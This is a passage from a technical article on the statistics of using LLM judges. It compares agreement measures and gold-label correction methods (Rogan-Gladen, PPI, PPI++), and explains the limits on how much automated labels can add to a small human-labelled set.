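High agreement isn't necessary for a correct ranking either. Dorner and colleagues built a judge that gave the right MMLU answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random, yet it preserved the model rankings almost perfectly. A correct answer matches the judge's 60% of the time and a wrong one about 13% of the time, so a true ten-point gap in accuracy between two models shrinks to about 4.7 points but keeps its direction. With enough questions, a gap of that size is still detectable.

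So a claim that bias cancels needs evidence about each system. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* reports that its judge scored outputs from GPT models 0.33 points higher than humans did, and outputs from Claude models 0.15 points higher. The difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but that is weak evidence of equal bias, because the estimated difference is more than half of the 0.33-point gap for GPT models.

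### A rare event

Suppose an evaluator has one million responses, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 900 of the harmful responses. Its specificity is 99%, so it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags are correct, about one in twelve. The naive estimate of the harmful rate, which is the share of responses flagged, is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate.

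The judge still agrees with 99% of the gold labels, but a judge that flagged nothing would agree with 99.9%. The table compares the two judges and also shows the first judge's results on a gold set that is half harmful and half harmless.

| Measure | Judge on the million | Same judge, half-harmful gold set | Judge that flags nothing, on the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 99.0% | 94.5% | 99.9% |
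| Cohen's kappa | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.3% | 98.9% | no flags |
| Judge bias, in points | +0.99 | −4.5 | −0.1 |

*Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, stays the same when the mix of items changes, as does J, but the other measures change. The bias even reverses direction, because misses outnumber false alarms on the half-harmful set. An evaluator who estimated the bias from that set would conclude that the judge undercounts harm.

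Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found high agreement with human raters but poor detection of unsupported labels. They studied pairs of English sentences in which one is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. In 19 of the 348 pairs (5.5%), the label was unsupported, meaning that no more than half of the human raters chose the intended sentence. Three language models judged the same pairs and agreed with the human majority on 93.7 to 95.3% of them, slightly more often than panels of five people did. But the models caught only 9 to 20% of the pairs with unsupported labels, compared with 47% for a single person. These detection rates are imprecise because there were only 19 such pairs. On a larger set in Quebec French, the models caught 38 to 46% and a single person caught 50%.

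Tang and Qu then filtered the English and French benchmarks with one of the models, which this time rated each sentence separately. Removing the pairs it flagged raised the scores of ten open language models by 5.6 points more than removing random pairs did. At most two of the 45 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking. The argument that bias cancels was roughly right about the ranking, but the scores were too high.

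### Choosing a measure

The agreement rate measures how often automated labels match human labels on the gold set's mix of items. It suits an evaluator who will use the individual labels, considers both kinds of mistake equally serious, and has a gold set with the same mix of items as the automated label set.

Kappa measures how much more two labellers agree than they would by chance, given how often each uses each label. This is useful for checking whether human annotators apply a rubric consistently, since neither annotator is the reference. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that a correction for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known. Kappa can also mislead, because the judge in the table would easily pass a threshold of 0.61 on the half-harmful set but fail badly on a random sample.

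Balanced accuracy and J answer how well the judge separates positives from negatives. They always rank judges in the same order, because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Collot and colleagues prefer them for comparing systems. If x is a system's true rate, the judge reports:

y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two systems, the measured difference between them is therefore J times the true difference. In the constructed example J is 0.76, so a true gap of ten points would appear as 7.6.

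Collot and colleagues tested two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 63 violations with 133 false alarms, and judge B caught 47 with 69 false alarms. B had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, but A had the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49, and Collot and colleagues consider A the better judge. However, B is better for reporting an uncorrected rate, because the true rate is 8.3% and B would report 11.6%, while A would report 19.6%. A also has little advantage for comparing systems when violation rates are near 8%. It shrinks differences between systems less, but its labels vary more by chance, and the two effects almost cancel.

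In a simulation of 100,000 cases, Collot and colleagues found that selecting judges by balanced accuracy identified the one that ranked systems best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for selecting by agreement rate. The simulation gave each judge the same error rates on every system, so it leaves out the problem Dorner and colleagues found on MMLU. About half of the simulated judges were also worse than chance, which is unlikely among judges an evaluator would seriously consider.

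With more than two labels, an evaluator should check agreement on each label separately. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), the judge matched one human rater on 35 of 38 responses that complied with a request and 18 of 21 refusals, but on only 5 of 27 responses labelled as safe help. The overall match rate, 69% of 105 responses, doesn't show that the judge usually missed one of the most common labels.

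If the evaluator plans to correct the automated average, the squared correlation between judge and human labels matters more than any of these measures. It is zero when the two are unrelated and one when they match perfectly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends discarding or improving a judge if this value is below 0.2. The value is about 0.37 for the judge in the constructed example but only 0.07 for the rare-event judge, despite 99% agreement and a J of 0.89, because so few of the rare-event judge's flags are right.

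### The uncertainty of a small check

A few dozen labels give only a rough estimate of agreement, whichever measure is used. If the judge matches the humans on 27 of 30 items, its agreement rate is 90%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 74% to 97%. The simpler formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would go past 100% here. A final test with 18 matches on 20 items gives an interval of about 70% to 97%.

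Counting passes and failures separately is more informative, but each count rests on fewer items. With Husain and Shankar's recommended numbers, a judge that caught 36 of 40 failures would have a sensitivity between about 77% and 96%. If it also approved all 40 passes, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 9%. In the rare-event example, that rate would produce nearly 90,000 false alarms alongside 1,000 harmful responses.

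Comparisons with human agreement have the same problem. The annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed on 80 of 90 items, which gives an interval of about 81% to 94%. The judge's 86.7% is within that interval, but so would be the rate of a judge several points worse. Larger checks can also be less precise than they appear. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* gives a margin of 0.66 points for its 3,864 items, but those items came from only 216 sessions. If the judge's mistakes cluster within sessions, the real margin is wider.

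Repeated testing makes a small check even weaker. A flowchart in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* has the developer test the judge against an expert and refine its prompt until agreement is acceptable. Suppose the judge's true agreement rate is 85% whatever the prompt, and the developer requires 27 matches out of 30. A single prompt has about a 32% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tries five prompts whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 86%. Real prompts make overlapping mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the developer would still be selecting partly for luck. Husain and Shankar's final test avoids this problem only if the developer runs it once.

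## Correcting an automated average with gold labels

A fairly inaccurate judge can still contribute to a reliable average if the calculation includes gold labels. In the constructed example, the judge flagged 9% of the automated tier and 8% of the 500 randomly chosen gold items, while humans found 5% of the gold items harmful. The main correction methods combine these figures differently, and their estimates of the harmful rate range from 5.5% to 6.3%.

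### Working back from the error rates

Rogan and Gladen published their estimator in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Collecting the terms that contain the true harmful rate, x, in the equation for the flagged rate, y, gives:

y = (1 − specificity) + J × x

The judge therefore flags a share of 1 − specificity even when nothing is harmful, and each percentage point of real harm adds J points to the flagged rate. Solving for x reverses both effects:

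x = (y − (1 − specificity)) / J

In the example, the judge flags 4.2% of harmless responses. Subtracting 4.2% from 9% leaves 4.8%, and dividing that by a J of 0.76 gives 6.3%.

The formula requires J to be nonzero and the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on the automated tier as on the gold set. Harmful responses can be more common in one than in the other. If the error rates were known exactly, the estimate would be unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, note that some bias can remain when the rates are estimated from a gold set. This bias shrinks as the gold set grows.

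### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not use sensitivity or specificity, only three averages:

PPI estimate = judge's average on the tier + (human average on the gold set − judge's average on the gold set)

In the example this is 9% + (5% − 8%) = 6%.

The corrected estimate is unbiased even with a bad judge. Suppose the judge's average is expected to exceed the true rate by B, which may be large or negative. On a random gold sample, the expected human average is the true rate and the expected judge average is the true rate plus B, so the expected difference, human minus judge, is −B. Adding this difference to the automated average cancels B and leaves the true rate in expectation. The evaluator doesn't need to know B in advance or assume anything about how the judge errs.

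For example, a judge that flags everything gives 100% + (5% − 100%) = 5%, which is the gold average. A judge that flags half of the responses at random also gives an unbiased estimate, but an imprecise one. Its standard error (how much the estimate varies from sample to sample) would be about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the gold labels alone.

The bias cancels only if B is the same on the gold set and the tier, which random selection ensures on average. The judge must also be built without the gold labels. Song and colleagues add that the evaluator must be able to get a prediction for every item. A judge that gives no rating for some of the worst responses would violate this condition, because the automated average would leave them out.

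Similar methods predate PPI. Survey statisticians call the same formula the difference estimator, as do Lee and colleagues. The American unemployment check of the 1930s was similar, but it scaled the register by a ratio instead of adding a difference. In 2018, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang combined automatic metrics with human ratings of machine-written text using control variates. This technique uses a quantity that is easy to measure and has a known average to adjust an estimate of one that is harder to measure. The 2023 work on PPI extended the approach beyond averages to quantities such as quantiles and regression coefficients.

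### Why plain PPI gains nothing in the example

The gold labels alone give an estimate of 5% with a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 500), or 0.97 percentage points. PPI has a standard error of 1.00 points, so the 100,000 automated labels have not made the estimate more precise.

This is because PPI has to estimate the judge's average error from the same 500 items. Humans found 25 of those items harmful, and the judge was also wrong on 25. The evaluator now estimates how far the judge's mistakes shift the average instead of how often responses are harmful. The two are about equally hard to estimate because each depends on about 25 cases in 500.

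With m gold items and N automated labels, the variance of the PPI estimate (its standard error squared) is:

Var(human − judge) / m + Var(judge) / N

The second term is negligible when N is very large. Since Var(human − judge) equals Var(human) − 2 × Cov(human, judge) + Var(judge), PPI then improves on the estimate from the gold labels alone only if Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge) is greater than one half. Song and colleagues' formula for the difference between the two variances leads to the same condition.

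For yes-or-no labels, this ratio equals the share of the judge's flags that are right minus the share of its passes that are wrong. In the example it is 20/40 − 5/460, or 0.49, so PPI just misses the threshold. The rare-event judge agreed with 99% of the gold labels but falls far short of the threshold, because only 8.3% of its flags were right. With that judge, plain PPI would have about ten times the variance of an estimate from the gold labels alone.

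### Weighting the judge by its usefulness

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic addressed this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by adding a weight, w:

PPI++ estimate = human average on the gold set + w × (judge's average on the tier − judge's average on the gold set)

A weight of zero gives the gold average and a weight of one gives plain PPI. The two judge averages have the same expected value, so any weight chosen independently of the gold labels leaves the estimate unbiased. The evaluator can therefore choose the weight that minimizes the variance:

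[Var(human) − 2w × Cov(human, judge) + w² × Var(judge)] / m + w² × Var(judge) / N

This is a quadratic in w, and its minimum is at:

w = N / (N + m) × Cov(human, judge) / Var(judge)

In the example, 4% of the gold items have a harmful label from both the judge and the humans. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.036, and the variance of the judge's labels is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736. Their ratio is 0.49 and the first factor is almost one, so the estimate is 5% + 0.49 × (9% − 8%), or about 5.5%, with a standard error of 0.77 points. Without the automated labels, the gold set would need about 790 items to reach that precision.

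A simpler count gives the same answer. In the gold set, half of the responses the judge flagged and 1.1% of those it passed were harmful. At those rates, the 9,000 flagged responses in the tier include 4,500 harmful ones and the 91,000 passed responses include about 990, so 5.5% of the tier is harmful. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels and large samples, this kind of calculation is equivalent to PPI++ with the best weight.

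When a judge rates items on a scale, applying a single weight to its ratings can be too crude. If human scores rise slowly between the judge's ratings of 1 and 2 but steeply between 2 and 3, calculating the average human score for each rating works better. Chen and colleagues simulated this case with 2,000 items, of which 5 to 20% had human scores. Plain PPI, PPI++ and the separate averages all produced confidence intervals that contained the true value about as often as intended, but the intervals from the separate averages were narrower.

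The weighted form also has precedents in survey statistics, where it is called a regression estimator. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) describes a later variant that builds on a method Chen and Chen published in 2000. The weight's main attraction, as *Prediction-Augmented Trees for Reliable Statistical Inference* (2025) notes, is that in large samples the confidence interval is never wider than the one from gold labels alone, whereas plain PPI can produce a wider one.

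### Why the answers differ

| Method | Estimate | Standard error, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive estimate | 9.0% | 0.09 | 8.8% to 9.2% |
| Gold labels alone | 5.0% | 0.97 | 3.1% to 6.9% |
| PPI++ | 5.5% | 0.77 | 4.0% to 7.0% |
| PPI | 6.0% | 1.00 | 4.0% to 8.0% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 6.3% | 1.33 | 3.7% to 8.9% |

All three corrected estimates start from the 5% that humans found and add a multiple of the one-point gap between the judge's 9% on the tier and its 8% on the gold set. The multiple is 0.49 for PPI++, 1 for PPI, and 1.32 (1/J) for Rogan-Gladen.

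The right multiple depends on what caused the gap. Here the gold set is a random sample, and by chance it contained 40 flagged responses instead of the expected 45. About half of all flags are right, so five missing flags correspond to about two and a half missing harmful responses, or half a percentage point. PPI++ adds roughly that amount. Rogan-Gladen treats the whole gap as a real difference in harm between the tier and the gold set, so it magnifies a gap that arose by chance.

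When harm really is more or less common in the gold set than in the responses being evaluated, Rogan-Gladen works better. Suppose the gold set had 250 harmful and 250 harmless responses, and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity as before. The judge would miss 50 harmful responses and raise about 10 false alarms, so it would appear to undercount harm by 7.9 points. PPI would raise the estimate to 16.9%, and PPI++ would give about 24%, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 6.3%.

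Lee and colleagues chose Rogan-Gladen for this reason. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% in the automated tier and varied from 25% to 75% in the gold set. Only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout. However, the simulated judge had the same error rates in both sets. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a real judge's error rates may depend on a response's length or style, so a gold set that differs from the automated tier in those respects can bias this method's estimates too. PPI++ is the better default when the gold set is a random sample.

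### What the comparisons found

For yes-or-no labels and large random gold samples, Chen and colleagues proved that plain PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. PPI++ with the best weight does at least as well as either, and reaches the lowest variance possible without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which finds the true rate and judge error rates that best fit all the labels together, also reaches this minimum.

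They then simulated sets of 2,000 items with true rates from 10% to 90%. The judges had sensitivities and specificities of 60% to 80%, and the gold sets had about 20, 100 or 200 items. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35 to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When both were 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. The choice of method matters more than usual here because all of these judges were weak. If sensitivity and specificity were both 95% and the true rate were 50%, the standard error calculated from the variance formulas would be only about 3% larger for PPI than for PPI++, and about 11% larger for Rogan-Gladen than for PPI++.

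Chen and colleagues also used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes. The researchers used a random 10% of them as the gold set and repeated the split 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the naive 90% interval never contained the true win rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen, which covers most of the possible range.

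PPI++ corrected for the judges' bias, but there is no sign that adding the judges' labels made the estimate more precise than the gold votes alone. By the usual formula, those 41 to 49 votes would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide.

Lee and colleagues compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with using the human gold labels alone. According to their formula, if a judge has equal sensitivity and specificity and there are unlimited automated labels, both must be at least about 85% for the correction to beat the gold labels alone. At 85%, it does so only when the true rate is near 50%. At 95%, the true rate must be between about 6% and 94%, so even that judge would not help estimate a harmful rate of 5%.

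None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a benchmark for following instructions. These limits apply to Rogan-Gladen but not to PPI++, which can gain something from any judge whose labels correlate with the human labels if the gold set is large enough.

In 10,000 simulated evaluations with 1,000 automated labels, 200 gold labels, and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Naive intervals almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's false alarms and misses canceled out. On Chatbot Arena data for six older models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in 95 to 99% of random splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

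### Testing a rate against a limit

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, adapted the Rogan-Gladen equation for this purpose. They convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags, then lower that second limit to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

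In the constructed example, a true harmful rate of 10% would produce a flagged rate of 4.2% + 0.76 × 10%, or 11.8%. To keep the risk of wrongly approving the model at 5%, the test subtracts 1.9 points for uncertainty and passes the model only if the judge flags less than 9.9%. The judge flagged 9%, so the evaluator can conclude that the true rate is below 10%. If the limit on the true rate were 8%, the flagged rate would have to be below about 8.5%, and the model would fail. An ordinary test on the 500 human labels would pass the model at the 8% limit, because it requires a harmful rate below 6.0% in the gold set and the humans found 5%.

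The test based on the judge is therefore not always more powerful. Feng and colleagues derived the condition under which it is more powerful and checked it on two datasets of toxic comments and on SafeRLHF, a dataset for judging the safety of model responses. The judge helped considerably when it had high sensitivity and few false alarms. Tests based on PPI usually detected safe models more often, especially with poor judges. A version of the new test that used the judge's exact error rates did better than all of them, which shows how much precision the test loses when it estimates those rates from a small gold set.

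Feng and colleagues defend the loss of power by pointing out that explicit error rates help an evaluator diagnose and choose a judge. These rates are useful, but an evaluator who tests with PPI++ can calculate them from the same gold set.

Their theorem allows the risk of approving an unsafe model to reach the chosen 5% plus an error term, although they describe the control as strict. The error term shrinks with the square roots of the tier size and of the numbers of positive and negative gold items. With only 25 harmful gold items, it may not be negligible.

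### Accepting some bias for a steadier estimate

Estimates from unbiased methods can vary widely from one small gold set to the next. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this variation by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. The method uses the gold set to calculate a range that should contain the judge's sensitivity with 75% probability, and another for its false-alarm rate. It then finds the true rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that together best fit all the labels. In the constructed example, the range for sensitivity would be roughly 69% to 87%.

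Shen and colleagues tested the method on the errors of a small toxicity classifier and on unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model. The method's mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of competing methods such as PPI++, with the largest gains when gold labels were scarce. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of gold labels, this is roughly equivalent to collecting 10% more of them. A second version groups the items by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately in each group. It reduced mean squared error by up to 23% on the classifier and by more than 30% on Alpaca-7B when there were few gold labels.

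However, wrong restrictions introduce bias. Shen and colleagues analysed the case in which the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. If the value is wrong, collecting more labels removes the advantage in variance but not the bias, so an unrestricted method eventually does better. When failures are rare, a mistake about the false-alarm rate matters most. Their theory does not cover the ranges used in the experiments, which are calculated from the same gold labels as the final estimate. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental, and the gain without grouping is modest.

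### When the gold set or the judge is too weak

Dividing by J is unreliable when J is close to zero. In the Chatbot Arena comparison between Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B, both judges had an estimated J of 0.14. A gold set of about 49 votes measures J with a standard error of about 0.14, so the true value could easily be zero or negative. Dividing by 0.14 also multiplies any error in the numerator by about seven.

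A small J makes the Rogan-Gladen estimate more biased as well. Lee and colleagues calculated how many gold items the estimate needs to be less biased than the naive one, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity and an even split between positive and negative items. By their approximate formula, it needs about three when both are 90%, about 30 at 60%, and about 110 at 55%.

PPI++ largely avoids the problem because its weight approaches zero along with J, so the estimate falls back on the human labels. However, the weight must itself be estimated. *No Free Lunch* (2025) examines the claim that PPI++ never does worse than gold labels alone, and points out that the method relies heavily on the small gold set even when the automated tier is infinite. For normally distributed scores, m gold items and an unlimited automated tier, estimating the weight multiplies the variance by (m − 2)/(m − 3).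 PPI++ then improves on the gold labels alone only if the squared correlation between judge and human scores exceeds 1/(m − 2). This threshold is 0.036 for 30 gold items and 0.002 for 500, so the added variance matters mainly when the judge is poor and the gold set is small.

A gold set can also contain too few positives. In the constructed example, the 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity runs from about 61% to 91%. Across that range, the Rogan-Gladen estimate falls from 8.5% to 5.5%, even if the false-alarm rate is exactly right. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for about three quarters of the estimate's variance in this example, because nearly all the responses are harmless.

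A random gold set of only 50 items would have about an 8% chance of containing no harmful ones. Sensitivity would then be zero divided by zero, so Rogan-Gladen could not produce an estimate. PPI++ would calculate a covariance of zero, give the judge no weight, and report a harmful rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. Plain PPI would still produce an estimate, but it would depend entirely on the false alarms. The estimate would be 5% if the judge flagged 2 of the 50 harmless items and −1% if it flagged 5.

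Intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable in such cases because they treat the uncertainty as symmetric and use the estimated error rates without adjustment. Lee and colleagues reduce the problem by adding one success and one failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, adjusting the flagged rate similarly, and shifting the centre of the interval slightly. In the constructed example, this changes the Rogan-Gladen interval from 3.7–8.9% to 3.8–9.2%. For the gold set with no harmful items and two false alarms, it gives an interval from zero to about 31%. That is too wide to be useful, but it represents the uncertainty far better than an estimate of 0% with no uncertainty.

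Chen and colleagues instead calculate intervals on the log-odds scale and convert them back, so they stay between zero and one. In their simulations, PPI and PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about as often as intended even with 20 gold labels, but no true rate was below 10%. For tiny gold sets or rare failures, Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds, which use exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation but give wider intervals. None of these adjustments provides the missing information about sensitivity, which requires more positive gold items.

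### What a corrected average leaves unknown

A corrected average doesn't show which labels are wrong, so it can't fix the list of flagged responses. An evaluator could remove 3,500 of the 9,000 flags to match the PPI++ estimate of 5.5%, but the remaining list could still contain thousands of harmless responses and would leave out all the harmful ones the judge missed.

Correcting the average for the whole tier can also make the averages for parts of it worse. Suppose a fifth of the 100,000 responses answer medical questions, and all of the judge's roughly 4,000 false alarms are among them, while its 1,000 misses are spread evenly across the tier. The judge's average is then 19 points too high on the medical responses and one point too low on the others, which averages out to the three-point bias seen in the gold set. Subtracting three points everywhere would leave the medical average 16 points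 too high and make the other average four points too low. To correct the medical average, an evaluator has to measure the judge's errors on medical gold items.

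## What happens when the automated tier grows and the gold set does not

An evaluator with 500 gold labels can easily extend the automated tier from 100,000 responses to ten million, because the judge labels all the added responses. If the evaluator reports the judge's average uncorrected, the extra labels only narrow the confidence interval around a wrong value. If the evaluator uses the gold set to correct the average, the extra labels add almost no precision, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 500 gold labels.

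### More labels without a correction

In the constructed example, the 95% confidence interval for the naive estimate of 9% runs from 8.8% to 9.2% with 100,000 labels and from 8.98% to 9.02% with 10 million. A hundred times as many labels make the interval ten times narrower, but the judge's bias stays the same. If that bias is exactly three percentage points, the true rate is 6%, and the naive estimate is about 33 standard errors too high with 100,000 labels and about 330 with 10 million.

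Ten million uncorrected automated labels estimate the harmful rate about as well as 63 randomly chosen human labels would, and much worse than the 500 gold labels the evaluator already has. An estimate from k human labels has an expected squared error of 0.06 × 0.94 / k. The naive estimate from the uncorrected labels has a squared error of about 0.03², however large the automated tier is. The two errors are equal when k is about 63.

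### The same effect in large surveys

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, analysed this effect in datasets that are large but not random, such as polls that people choose to answer. If a dataset records a share f of a population, its average differs from the population average by:

Error = data defect correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × standard deviation

The data defect correlation is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's value and whether the dataset includes that person. Under random sampling it is zero on average. The formula follows because the error equals the covariance between value and inclusion, divided by f. That covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of inclusion is √(f(1 − f)), which gives the three factors above. The identity is exact and needs no statistical assumptions.

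Even a tiny correlation can make a large sample much less accurate. Meng estimated it at about −0.005 for Donald Trump's voters in a large 2016 election survey, meaning they were very slightly less likely to report their preference. With that correlation, the answers of 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The error would be about 2.5 percentage points, while the usual margin of error would be less than 0.07 points. The survey's errors also tended to be further outside the usual intervals in states with more voters. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found the same pattern for Trump's vote in 2024. The estimates for small states such as Vermont and Wyoming were off by no more than two standard errors, while those for the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, were off by more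 than ten.

Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination are a rare case where such errors could be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of US adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical sample | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points too high |
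| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points too high |

The smallest survey recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses, and its intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Delphi–Facebook estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people, partly because its sample contained too few people without a college degree and its weights did not correct for education. But the Census survey did weight for education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) describes a similar case in India, where a survey with a median sample of 25,000 estimated vaccine uptake less accurately than one with 2,700.

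*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Delphi side, objects that Meng's framework covers only sampling bias, and that the data defect correlation doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for other purposes, such as tracking trends. The second objection is a weak defence here, because the errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, which distorted the trend in uptake too. The first objection limits the parallel with automated judges.

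A judge's mistakes are errors in the recorded values, and Meng states that the identity applies only when those values can be trusted. Since the judge labels every response, the sampling fraction f is one and the formula gives an error of zero, even if thousands of labels are wrong. For both the evaluator and the pollster, more data narrows the interval without reducing the bias. The evaluator can address this more easily, because a person can label any response chosen from the automated tier. People who never answer surveys are hard to reach, and Bradley and colleagues could measure the error only because someone else had counted vaccinations.

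### What more labels add to a corrected estimate

With m gold items, N automated labels, and ρ for the correlation between judge and human labels, the variance of the PPI++ estimate with the best weight splits into two parts:

Var(human) × (1 − ρ²) / m + Var(human) × ρ² / (N + m)

The judge's labels account for a share ρ² of the variation in the human labels. Every item has a judge label, so the uncertainty this share adds to the estimate shrinks as the automated tier grows. Only the human labels on the gold items capture the remaining share, so the uncertainty it adds stays fixed until the evaluator collects more gold labels.

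In the constructed example, ρ² is 0.37. The table assumes that the judge keeps flagging 9% of responses as the tier grows and that the gold set stays at 500. The last column gives the number of gold labels that would give the same precision without a judge.

| Automated labels | Naive margin, in points | PPI++ margin, in points | Equivalent gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | ±1.91 | 500 |
| 500 | ±2.51 | ±1.72 | 614 |
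| 2,000 | ±1.25 | ±1.60 | 711 |
| 10,000 | ±0.56 | ±1.54 | 773 |
| 100,000 | ±0.18 | ±1.52 | 792 |
| 10,000,000 | ±0.02 | ±1.52 | 794 |

The first 10,000 automated labels provide more than 90% of the possible gain, and the next 9.99 million add about as much as 20 more gold labels would. With N automated labels and m gold labels, the automated tier achieves N / (N + m) of the largest possible reduction in variance, so a tier 20 times the size of the gold set achieves 95% of it.

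With unlimited automated labels, only the first part of the variance remains. Dividing the variance of the gold labels alone, Var(human) / m, by that part gives the ceiling on the *sample efficiency factor*, which is how many times larger the gold set would have to be to give the same precision without the automated labels:

Maximum sample efficiency factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example this factor is about 1.6, so unlimited automated labels are worth roughly 300 extra gold labels. A judge with a ρ² of 0.5 can double the effective size of the gold set, and one with 0.9 can multiply it by ten. The rare-event judge, with a ρ² of 0.07, can add only 8%.

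For yes-or-no labels, Dorner and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best weight has the lowest possible variance among unbiased methods that use only the two sets of labels, so no other method of this kind would raise this ceiling. The proof does not cover methods that also model how the labels depend on each prompt, or methods that accept some bias, such as the one by Shen and colleagues.

### When a judge can at most double the gold set

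The ceiling depends on how well the judge predicts human labels, and newly released models are often better than the models available to judge them. Dorner and colleagues showed that if the evaluated model's true score is at least as high as the judge's agreement rate, and that rate is at least 50%, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective size of the gold set.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge makes 100 mistakes grading them. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and all its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. Half of its rejections are then mistaken. To correct the average, the evaluator has to estimate how common these mistaken rejections are, and they are as common as the wrong answers the evaluator originally wanted to count. In this best case, ρ² is 0.44 and the sample efficiency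 factor is 1.8. If the model and the judge each made only ten mistakes, the factor would be 1.98.

The judge in the constructed example just meets the theorem's conditions, because 95% of the gold responses are harmless and the judge agrees with the humans on 95%. To do better than doubling the gold set, a judge's mistakes must be rarer than the failures it counts. This is hard to achieve in safety evaluations, where failures are rare. The rare-event judge falls short because it is wrong on 1% of responses when only 0.1% are harmful.

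Dorner and colleagues also derived a limit for better judges. If a judge makes at least ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated model, it can multiply the gold set's value by at most 2/ε, provided the model's score and the agreement rate are both at least 50%. For example, if the model fails on 5% of answers and the judge errs on 1%, the limit is ten. The actual factor may be lower, since the kinds of mistake also matter.

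High agreement with humans does not guarantee that a judge's labels will improve on the gold set alone, even when the judge is unbiased. Suppose 2.6% of responses are harmful and a judge flags 2.6% of them at random. It agrees with humans about 95% of the time and its flag rate is correct, but its labels are unrelated to the human labels and add nothing to the gold set. If the evaluator knew that the judge was unbiased, the automated average would be enough on its own. But the evaluator can only learn this from the gold set, and estimating the bias takes as many gold labels as estimating the harmful rate directly.

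A judge that grades answers by solving the questions itself can also be nearly useless. In the two-choice case that reverses model rankings, the evaluated model correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some others, and the sample efficiency factor is at most 1.125.

### What real judges achieved

Dorner and colleagues calculated the maximum factor from the correlations they measured on existing benchmarks. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the factor stayed below two, often well below, except when these models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 predicted which answer experts would prefer, the factor came close to two for some of the six models but did not reach it. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the factor stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

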